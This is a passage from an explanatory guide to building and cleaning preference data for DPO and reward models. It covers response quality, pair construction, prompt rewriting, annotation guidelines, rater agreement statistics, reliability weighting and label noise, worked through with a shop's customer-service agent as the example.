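No answer in these training sets had more than three sections, yet the model ended up writing 81. It extrapolated the step from two sections to three until it was putting almost every word in bold. DPO must have raised the probability of answers that nobody had compared, so the theorem does not hold literally for real networks. It still serves as a warning that DPO never directly rewards a response that is absent from the data. Whether such a response becomes more probable depends on how the network generalises, which can go well beyond what anyone wanted.

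### Varying the quality of each side

To measure the effect of quality, Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an eight-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. They then varied one response in the pair at a time.

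The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. In this test, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7 per cent.

| Chosen response (rejected: worst) | Win rate | Rejected response (chosen: best) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8% | High | 33.6% |
| Medium | 26.7% | Medium | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | Low | 34.5% |
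| Best | 36.5% | Worst | 36.5% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9, even though it was the larger change on the reward model's scale. In this dataset, the win rate and the scores for general knowledge and following instructions all rise at every step as the rejected response gets worse. The trend is small, and Pan and colleagues report no steady trend for the rejected side. Their smaller dataset, with 4,603 prompts from the Open Assistant project, shows no such pattern.

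These results don't fully separate the two effects, because a better chosen response also widens the quality gap if the rejected one stays the same. Pan and colleagues therefore built more datasets. When they kept the gap at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, better chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0 per cent. When they kept the chosen responses identical, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the win rate only from 31.6 to 33.0 per cent, and in lower-quality data, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 points raised the win rate from 28.4 to 29.2 per cent. Within this range, the quality of the chosen response clearly mattered more than the gap.

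The chosen responses come close to being a ceiling when they stay fixed, perhaps because experts wrote them, while the rejected responses always come from the current policy. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small $\beta$, DPO then does almost the same thing as imitating the chosen responses. Training against the policy's own responses in proportion to how often it produces them has no effect on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so only the training towards the chosen responses matters. When they tried this on UltraFeedback, DPO reached a win rate of 37.6 per cent and plain imitation 35.8, and the two differed by less than a point on each of the other four tests. A shop that paired expert replies with the agent's latest attempts would therefore gain little from the pairing.

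### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues tested the opposite possibility, that a model can improve by comparing two responses that are both worse than its own. They hypothesise that the difference in quality between the two, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve the model even when imitating the better response would harm it.

They first removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that people rated about as highly as Llama 3.2 3B or higher. Training Llama 3.2 3B to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average score on eight tests from 57.8 to 54.0, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 59.0. The larger Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9 before training, 56.1 after imitation and 64.5 after DPO. The 8B model also improved slightly, to 64.3, when it was trained to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's, and declined to 63.2 when the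 researchers reversed the labels.

A larger test used the recipe for Tülu 3, one of the strongest open models of its size when it came out in 2024. Its developers collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from a pool of models, some with around 70 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o score the answers, which cost about $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The developers then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

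Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but removed all the strong models. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote every chosen response, and the 1.5B version wrote every rejected one. The researchers assumed the larger model's answer was better, so no judge checked the pairs. They repeated this with other pairs of small models.

| Preference data | Average score on 11 tests |
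|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |

The 0.4-point difference between the last two rows is best read as a tie. Qwen 3B's average of 57.5 was about the same as the starting model's, but on one mathematics test it scored 63.1 and the starting model scored 31.2. The trained model's rise to 42.6 on that test could be ordinary learning from better answers. The instruction-following result is more striking, because the trained model reached 78.6 even though Qwen 3B scored 64.0, below the starting model's 71.3.

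Geng and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, using a simple classifier in place of a language model. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of this angle for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and $\alpha_r$ for the weaker teacher that supplies the rejected ones. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, which initially brings it closer to the correct one if

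$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, e$$

where $e$ measures how far the errors that remain in that difference overlap with the student's own errors. For a student that is right 80 per cent of the time and teachers that are right 70 and 60 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.096. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so $e$ is close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such pairs of teachers would improve the student, although both are worse than it is. For a student that is already right 95 per cent of the time, the left side drops to 0.007, and a much smaller overlap would cancel the benefit.

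The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but real models' errors are not. An error that both teachers make cancels in the subtraction, but the trained model learns an error that only the better teacher makes. Geng and colleagues may have found an example in their safety tests. Qwen 3B is easier than Qwen 1.5B to trick into answering harmful requests, and training on this pair lowered the model's score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts the datasets share probably account for much of the decline.

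### How good the chosen response has to be

To find the limits of this approach, Geng and colleagues paired the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 combinations and always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored samples from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The benefit of DPO grew with the gap between the two models' scores up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

Once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the one being trained, better responses added little. Responses from Qwen 1.5B, which was 11.4 points weaker than the starting model on average, still helped, but by less than the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses would suggest. The only harmful datasets paired responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B or 14B model. Both responses in those pairs became less probable during training, and the researchers suspect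 that this suppressed good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than those of the model being trained.

This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen response mattered most and the gap between it and the rejected response hardly mattered. Both teams used Tülu-3-8B-SFT in these experiments, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement. However, their results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback data, preferring the fourth-best response to the worst raised the win rate from 12.7 to 25.8 per cent, more than half of the gain from using the best. Chosen responses that were merely better than the rejected ones therefore helped there too, but without a score for the model's own answers on the same scale, it is unclear whether the fourth-best responses were weaker than the model's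 own.

Several differences in setup could account for the rest:

- **Range of quality.** UltraFeedback contains many answers from older models. If Pan and colleagues' lower tiers fell below the threshold and their gaps were already wide enough, chosen quality would matter and the gap would not, as they found.
- **Choice of test.** Pan and colleagues' main evidence is the AlpacaEval win rate. Going from low to best chosen responses added 10.7 points there but only 2.9 on average across their other four tests. Geng and colleagues judged success by an average of 11 tests, in which a large gain in conversation counts for less.
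- **Strength of the penalty.** Geng and colleagues used $\beta$ values of 5 and 10, but divided each response's log-probability by its length. For a response of 709 tokens, the average for the chosen ones in their best dataset, that is equivalent to about 0.007 or 0.014 in the ordinary loss. Pan and colleagues used 0.1. By their own formula, a lower value lets the policy move further beyond the chosen responses.
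- **Tuning.** Geng and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each dataset, which may have rescued some weak data. Pan and colleagues kept them fixed.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know which matters most. For the shop, a sensible starting point would be to pair chosen replies about as good as the agent's own with rejected replies that are clearly worse. Paying for better chosen replies is more likely to be worthwhile for making conversation pleasant than for getting refunds right, which an automatic check can test directly.

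### Unwanted differences within a pair

A quality gap is useful only if the model can tell what it consists of. If the better reply about the kettle applies the right rule but also contains emojis and is twice as long, the label rewards all three. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much of the difference between two responses is worth learning:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

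Here $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected one's, $e$ is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two pairs of replies about the kettle both have a score difference of 1.0, which makes the numerator 0.23. The replies in the first pair are 12 edits and 5 units of log-probability apart, so its DCRM is 0.013. Those in the second are 60 edits and 15 units apart, so its DCRM is 0.003. The first pair scores higher because its replies have the same difference in quality but differ far less in other ways.

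Huang and Goyal used several common methods to build datasets from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained small models on them. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B, with DCRM on a relative scale. These win rates come from a different AI judge, so they are comparable only with one another.

| Source of the two responses | How they were labelled | Average DCRM | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
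| No preference training | None | None | 14.2% |
| The model itself | Best and worst of five by reward model | 7.53 | 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Best and worst of five by reward model | 3.15 | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Best and worst of five by reward model | 1.68 | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 1.17 | 20.0% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Gemma always chosen | 0.44 | 10.3% |

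The last row is close to Geng and colleagues' rule of always choosing the stronger model's response, but here it made both this model and Llama 2 7B worse on three of four measures. One likely reason is that Gemma and Mistral come from different developers and have different styles, whereas Geng and colleagues paired models from the same family. Gemma's responses contained more emojis, for example, and the trained models picked up such traits. The rule was also less accurate here. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher in only about 70 per cent of pairs, while GPT-4o's judgements matched the size rule on 80.5 per cent of the Qwen pairs.

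Distance between responses is probably not the whole problem, because Geng and colleagues' pairs also differed a lot in wording. A difference that is always in the same direction is more harmful than one that varies at random, just as bias in labels is more harmful than noise. DCRM does not distinguish consistent differences from random ones.

Across the datasets, DCRM had a moderate correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Part of DCRM's correlation may reflect the benefit of sampling responses from the model being trained. Huang and Goyal tested DCRM more directly by using it to choose pairs from existing responses, taking the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the win rate from 22.8 to 24.8 per cent with the model's own responses and from 19.4 to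 21.7 per cent with Mistral's. For Llama 2 7B, the gain with its own responses was only 0.05 points, perhaps because those responses were already very similar.

However, similarity alone is not enough. When Huang and Goyal ignored the reward gap and chose the most similar pairs, Llama 2 7B's win rate fell from 22.4 to 14.8 per cent. The shop could get similar pairs with a clear difference by editing the agent's replies, for instance by correcting a wrong refund limit and leaving the rest unchanged.

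### Prompts that lead to useful pairs

The quality of both responses in a pair also depends on the prompt. If a customer's message is so vague that every reply is a guess, sampling more replies may never produce a good one. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality, then sampled several responses to each from Llama 3 8B. The best and worst responses to clear prompts both scored higher than their counterparts for poor prompts.

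They then tried rewriting the prompts. Their procedure samples two responses from the model in training and scores both with a reward model. If either score is below a threshold, GPT-4o rates the prompt on criteria such as clarity, completeness and whether it is answerable. It then explains what is wrong and rewrites the prompt. The model in training answers the new version, and the cycle can run up to three times. About 70 per cent of the original responses scored below the threshold, so the procedure must have sent most prompts for rewriting.

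With 32,000 prompts and DPO, this raised Llama 3 8B's AlpacaEval win rate from 11.9 to 18.8 per cent. For Mistral 7B the rise was smaller, from 13.0 to 14.6. The other ways of improving the data that they tried on Llama did not match this:

| Change to the data for Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9% |
| Removing examples with weak responses | 9.0% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 9.8% |
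| Refining the responses instead | 11.8% |
| Rewriting weak prompts after a diagnosis | 18.8% |

The paraphrasing result suggests that the diagnosis matters, not just the new wording. Removing weak examples also leaves less data, so that row doesn't show that weak prompts are worth keeping unchanged. Gains were smaller when the model kept generating new pairs over three rounds of training, with rewriting adding only 0.3 and 0.7 points to the win rate in two such setups.

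A rewritten prompt is useful only if it still represents what users ask. Human reviewers found that 88.4 per cent of the new prompts kept the original task's core intent, so more than one in ten did not. Rewriting can also make a prompt too clear. When a customer writes "it's broken, sort it out", the agent needs to learn to ask which order she means, and it can't practise this if GPT-4o has added the order number and delivery date. The shop should repair prompts that are vague because of how the dataset was built, such as messages with a missing attachment, and keep those that are vague because customers write that way.

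## Collecting human judgements and measuring their reliability

Before anyone at the shop labels a pair, the owner has to decide whose judgement the labels should record. Ouyang and colleagues wanted labels that matched their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room and chose raters partly for their agreement with the researchers' own rankings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this approach extension, since the raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases. Extension suits labels about the returns policy, which the owner sets, but it suits labels about tone less well, because customers know better than the owner which apologies sound sincere.

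### Guidelines, raters and the pilot

A good guideline leads two people who have never met to the same label.

| Guideline | Text |
|---|---|
| Vague | Choose the reply that is more helpful and professional. |
| Usable | Check the order record. Prefer the reply that applies the right limit: 30 days for a change of mind, 90 days for damage. Accept the customer's account of damage unless the record contradicts it. If both replies apply the right limit, prefer the one that refunds the right amount. Only then compare clarity and courtesy, and give no credit for length. Mark a tie if you would have to guess, and "neither" if both replies break a rule. Give your reason in one sentence. |

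If the instructions are vague, one rater may take "helpful" to mean generous and another may take it to mean accurate. Usable instructions rank the criteria and explain how to handle a common unclear case. NVIDIA's series of preference datasets also moved towards more detailed instructions. For *HelpSteer* (2023), raters received criteria for every level of the scale, along with worked examples. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters received guidance to focus on the substance of a response. A language model then classified their written reasons and found that only 5.9 per cent mentioned style, though written reasons may leave out what swayed a rater.

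Raters also need the right knowledge. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions label about 40,000 pairs of responses. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software experience for code and fluency for tasks in other languages. They could search the internet but not use language models, which might have made the judgement for them. Three to five people judged each pair independently, chose one of six strengths of preference or "neither response is valid", and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

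A pilot tests the guideline before the main work starts. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which several raters label the same material, and the organisers measure agreement and revise whatever was ambiguous. Raters who join later first label a few gold-set items, which already have carefully checked answers. If they do badly, the organisers can retrain them, but improving the guideline is preferable.

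*Thomson* (2026), which covers work with costly experts such as clinicians, recommends screening the draft against a checklist before the pilot. Raters should first label alone, then discuss only selected cases. If the shop's staff talked before labelling, they might agree simply because the manager had spoken.

Guideline revision continues after the pilot. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) found that external raters had many of the same difficulties internal raters had already reported. The study used the internal raters' comments to improve the guidelines and video tutorials for the external raters. A team that outsources labelling could also have a few of its own staff label some items. It should also mix unmarked gold-set items into the daily work. A rater who misses several of these items needs help, but if most raters miss the same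 item, the guideline or the gold label is probably wrong.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two members of staff judge the same 100 pairs.

| | Second rater prefers reply A | Second rater prefers reply B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater prefers reply A | 35 | 15 |
| First rater prefers reply B | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 70 pairs. Each chooses reply A half the time, so they would agree on about 50 if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

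$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.4$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The chance term depends on how often raters use each label. If both chose reply A 80 per cent of the time, they would agree by chance on 68 per cent of pairs, and the same 70 per cent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.06. *PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5 per cent of items but kappa was 0. Their labels may be accurate, but they give no evidence that the raters could agree on which items to reject.

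For graded preferences, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Published values depend heavily on which judgements the researchers removed. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team kept only the three ratings that agreed most and its contractor removed raters it did not trust. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept every judgement and reported kappas for preferences of 0.389 on HelpSteer2 and 0.268 on MultiPref, another public dataset. Wang and colleagues' much higher figure of 0.890 was calculated after outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs had been removed.

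This kind of filtering raises agreement even when it doesn't improve accuracy. If five people choose between two replies by tossing coins, at least three will always choose the same reply, so keeping the three judgements that agree most produces perfect agreement. The shop should calculate kappa before it removes any judgements.

### What a second and third opinion buy

If three raters are each right 75 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the probability that their majority is right is

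$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

With five raters it is 90 per cent. The shop can get the 84 per cent with an average of about 2.4 judgements per pair instead of three. Two raters settle the majority when they agree, so the shop needs a third only for the 37.5 per cent of pairs on which they differ. Repeat judgements still take effort away from labelling new pairs, so it makes sense to collect them only on a sample, to measure reliability, and on the pairs that matter most.

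The calculation fails when raters share a bias. Suppose that a fifth of the pairs contain a confident reply that misstates the policy, and that each rater is right on only 15 per cent of those pairs but on 90 per cent of the others. Each rater is right 75 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of three is right on only 79 per cent of pairs, and a larger group can't get past 80 per cent, because it would be wrong on nearly every pair with a confident false reply. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that such a limit exists whenever a shared influence can push the whole group below chance. If the influence makes everyone less accurate but doesn't push them below chance, adding raters still helps, but more slowly.

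*Odds Law* also gives the number of independent raters that a group of $n$ is worth, judged by how much its share of votes varies:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' errors. In the example it is 0.48, so even a very large group is worth only about two independent raters. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for groups of AI models.

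Shared bias also inflates agreement. Two raters who are each right 75 per cent of the time agree on 62.5 per cent of pairs if their mistakes are independent. In the example with confident false replies, they agree on 80.5 per cent. If each prefers reply A half the time, kappa rises from 0.25 to 0.61, although neither rater has become more accurate. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI judges, therefore treats agreement as a sign of either a correct label or a shared bias. The shop can test for shared bias by including confident false replies in its gold set.

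### Why raters disagree

Annotators may disagree because of carelessness, an ambiguous question or different values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats mistakes and unclear instructions as noise to fix, and disagreements rooted in people's beliefs and experiences as signal to record. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that the causes interact, since people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

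Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. They then examined samples of the disagreements by hand. The table shows the main causes, and one pair can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
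| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. But assigning causes also takes judgement, and the researchers' own agreement on them had kappas just under 0.6. Many of the preferences concern length and format, which a guideline can settle without overriding anyone's values.

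In the shop's data, the three kinds of disagreement call for different remedies:

| Kind of disagreement | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater misses easy gold-set items or contradicts an earlier judgement | Retrain the rater or discard the labels |
| Ambiguous question | Raters' reasons assume different facts, such as when the lid cracked | Add the missing fact or revise the guideline |
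| Difference of value | Raters accept the same facts, keep to their answers and give different priorities | Have the owner decide, or keep both views |

A majority vote makes all three look the same. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one response almost as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

### When raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings do not express a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The paper proposes testing whether a rater's answers stay consistent over time, when the wording changes, when the order changes, and across different items that involve the same value. These tests would not catch a rater who always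 takes "helpful" to mean "generous", because that rater is consistent.

The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to having no real opinion, 14 to views formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common each problem is among ratings in general.

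The wording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One researcher judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. But raters on average scored the first reactor request 15 points higher, so some of them may have seen a real difference in the wording.

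Ghafouri and colleagues tested how excluding inconsistent raters affects harm labels in PluriHarms. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so the two halves' ratings did not scatter around the same mean. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority vote whether each prompt scored above 50. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

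This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered labels are better. A rater who separates mild from serious privacy risks will give more varied scores on that topic than one who gives every privacy question an 80, so the first rater may count as less consistent. The simulation also had no comparison with a random half of the raters, which would show how many labels change by chance. An appendix reports 17 changed prompts for panels of consistent raters and 11 for panels of inconsistent ones, but does not relate either count to the 18.6 per cent. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

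Their practical advice doesn't depend on that result. They suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5 per cent adds about 5 per cent to the cost of labelling. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the shop would have to measure it with repeated items rather than screen for it when choosing raters.

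### When several answers are acceptable

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite concern, that combining judgements discards valid disagreement. A person asked when Malaysia became independent might reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A training target with a single winner keeps only one of these answers.

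Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of its three responses as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so selecting a single winner would have discarded at least one response that most judges accepted. In 44 cases, no response was a unique winner.

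The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure shows that people often accept several answers, but not that they agree on which ones. Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnostic, not an estimate for Malaysia, and they did not train a model on the results.

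Their criticism of forced choices does not depend on the 79 per cent. A rater who must pick one response will pick a winner even when both are fine. Allowing ties reduces this problem, and asking whether each response is acceptable preserves information that a preference label loses. The two papers are also compatible if the shop distinguishes raters who contradict themselves from those who disagree with others. A member of staff who gives the same generous answer a month later has a stable view, even if all her colleagues are stricter.

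### Weighting raters by their reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, weight raters by their estimated accuracy instead of excluding them. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), assumes that each pair of responses has an unobserved true label: one response is better, the other is better, or they tie. It estimates these labels from everyone's votes, then uses them to estimate each rater's accuracy. It then re-estimates the labels with more weight on the accurate raters, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Two raters who are right 90 per cent of the time can then outvote three who are right 60 per cent of the time.

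RGPO drops the pairs it classes as ties and multiplies each remaining pair's loss by

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$$

where $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, after adjusting for the raters' reliability, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. At $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split between equally reliable raters gets 0.51. Since $s$ can't be negative, the weight never falls below 0.5, and a disputed pair always counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

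Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO and two of its variants, including SimPO, which uses no reference model. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The table shows some of the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, which has harder requests.

| Model, data and method | AlpacaEval: untrained | Ordinary | With RGPO | Arena-Hard: untrained | Ordinary | With RGPO |
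|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiPref, DPO | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen, MultiPref, DPO | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen, MultiPref, SimPO | 49.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2, DPO | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama, HelpSteer2, SimPO | 30.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 6.1% | 26.1% |

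RGPO raised the score in 32 of the 36 comparisons, often by only a point or two. The largest gains came where ordinary SimPO had made the model much worse. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model with RGPO was still worse than the untrained one.

Most of the benefit seems to come from re-estimating the labels. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, re-estimating the labels alone gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 37.5 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for weighting the loss alone. Re-estimating also raises the share of ties in MultiPref from 12 to 29 per cent, so RGPO trains on fewer disputed pairs. Dropping the pairs that raters felt least confident about raised the win rate only to 36.1 per cent, so discarding doubtful pairs probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

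The evidence covers only two datasets and models of up to eight billion parameters. HelpSteer2 lacks rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgements as a single rater. That reduces about a thousand raters to six, so the reliability scores can't describe any individual. Even with real identities, the method needs enough judgements from each person, and the lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very little.

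RGPO measures reliability against labels that it infers from the same raters, so it will treat a bias that most of them share as accuracy. It also cannot distinguish a careless rater from one with consistent minority views, and may give both a low weight. It is therefore better suited to judgements about whether a reply followed the returns policy than to disagreements about how generous the policy should be.

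## Finding and removing bad pairs

Weighting raters by reliability requires several judgements of each pair, but many preference datasets record only one. Anyone who takes over such a dataset has to look for wrong labels another way, usually by having a second model score every pair.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose that 90 per cent of careful judges would prefer the reply that refunds the kettle, but staff sometimes click the wrong button, which reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. If $p$ is the true preference, the share of labels that favour the refund is

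$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this probability is 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so one wrong label in five cuts the learned difference by more than half, from $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$.

The better reply still wins a majority of the labels as long as fewer than half of them are wrong, but its margin is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of wrong labels. More data can make up for the weaker signal. For closely matched replies, telling which is better takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20 per cent noise and 25 times at 40 per cent.

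However, extra data does not restore the size of the differences. Without noise, a reply that 99 per cent of judges prefer has a score advantage of 4.60, more than twice the 2.20 for one that 90 per cent prefer. With 20 per cent noise, the advantages are 1.35 and 1.05. The reward model still scores both rejected replies lower, but its scores show little about which mistake is more serious. Halving $\beta$ would give the same policy if all scores shrank by half, but no single value of $\beta$ can correct uneven shrinkage.

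Errors that follow a pattern have a different effect. Suppose a polite refusal is the right answer in a quarter of the shop's pairs, and a staff member who dislikes refusals reverses 80 per cent of those labels and no others. The overall share of wrong labels is still 20 per cent.

| Wrong labels | Score advantage of the right reply, refund cases | Score advantage of the right reply, refusal cases |
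|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 20% of all pairs, at random | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 80% of refusal cases, no others | 2.20 | −1.05 |

Random errors weaken the lesson everywhere, whereas the patterned ones reverse it in the refusal cases.

### How many labels are wrong

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model called FsfairX to score both responses in every pair in five open datasets. In TuluDPO (the preference data from the Tülu 3 recipe), ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response scored higher in only about 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, possibly because its rejected responses often have obvious faults such as syntax errors.

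In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated noise with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's high-confidence predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | AI judge | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
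| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI judge | 1.4% |

Both studies measure how often a model disagrees with the labels, which does not prove that the labels are wrong. Their results for the same dataset, UltraFeedback, also differ widely, with FsfairX contradicting 20 to 30 per cent of the labels and Cleanlab flagging 6 per cent. The 39 per cent for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset about helpful and harmless answers, needs particular care because Pan and colleagues train on single responses and appear to have counted noise in the same way. The chosen response in one pair can be worse than the rejected response in another, so a model that sees responses one at a time may flag labels that are correct as comparisons.

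FsfairX also makes mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that it scored 84.7 per cent on an early benchmark but 63.1 per cent on one built from people's choices between chatbot answers. If a reward model and a set of labels are each right on 85 per cent of pairs and their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 75 per cent of pairs, although only 15 per cent of the labels are wrong. They would agree about as often if the labels were perfect and the reward model were right on 75 per cent of pairs.

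Some disputed labels do little harm. In HelpSteer, the differences between the two responses' scores cluster around zero, which suggests that many pairs are near ties. Careful people legitimately disagree about other pairs.

The shop can estimate its error rate by rechecking a sample of labels. Suppose a reward model contradicts 250 of the shop's 1,000 labels. Staff recheck 50 of those and 50 of the other 750, and find 20 wrong in the first group and three in the second. That implies about 100 errors among the contradicted labels and 45 among the rest, or 14.5 per cent overall. With so few checks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 21 per cent. Even so, the reward model's 25 per cent is probably too high, and nearly a third of the errors may be in pairs where the model agreed with the label.

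### Combining several filters

Djuhera and colleagues used their scores to build a cleaner dataset, UltraMix, from all five sources. The first version took four steps:

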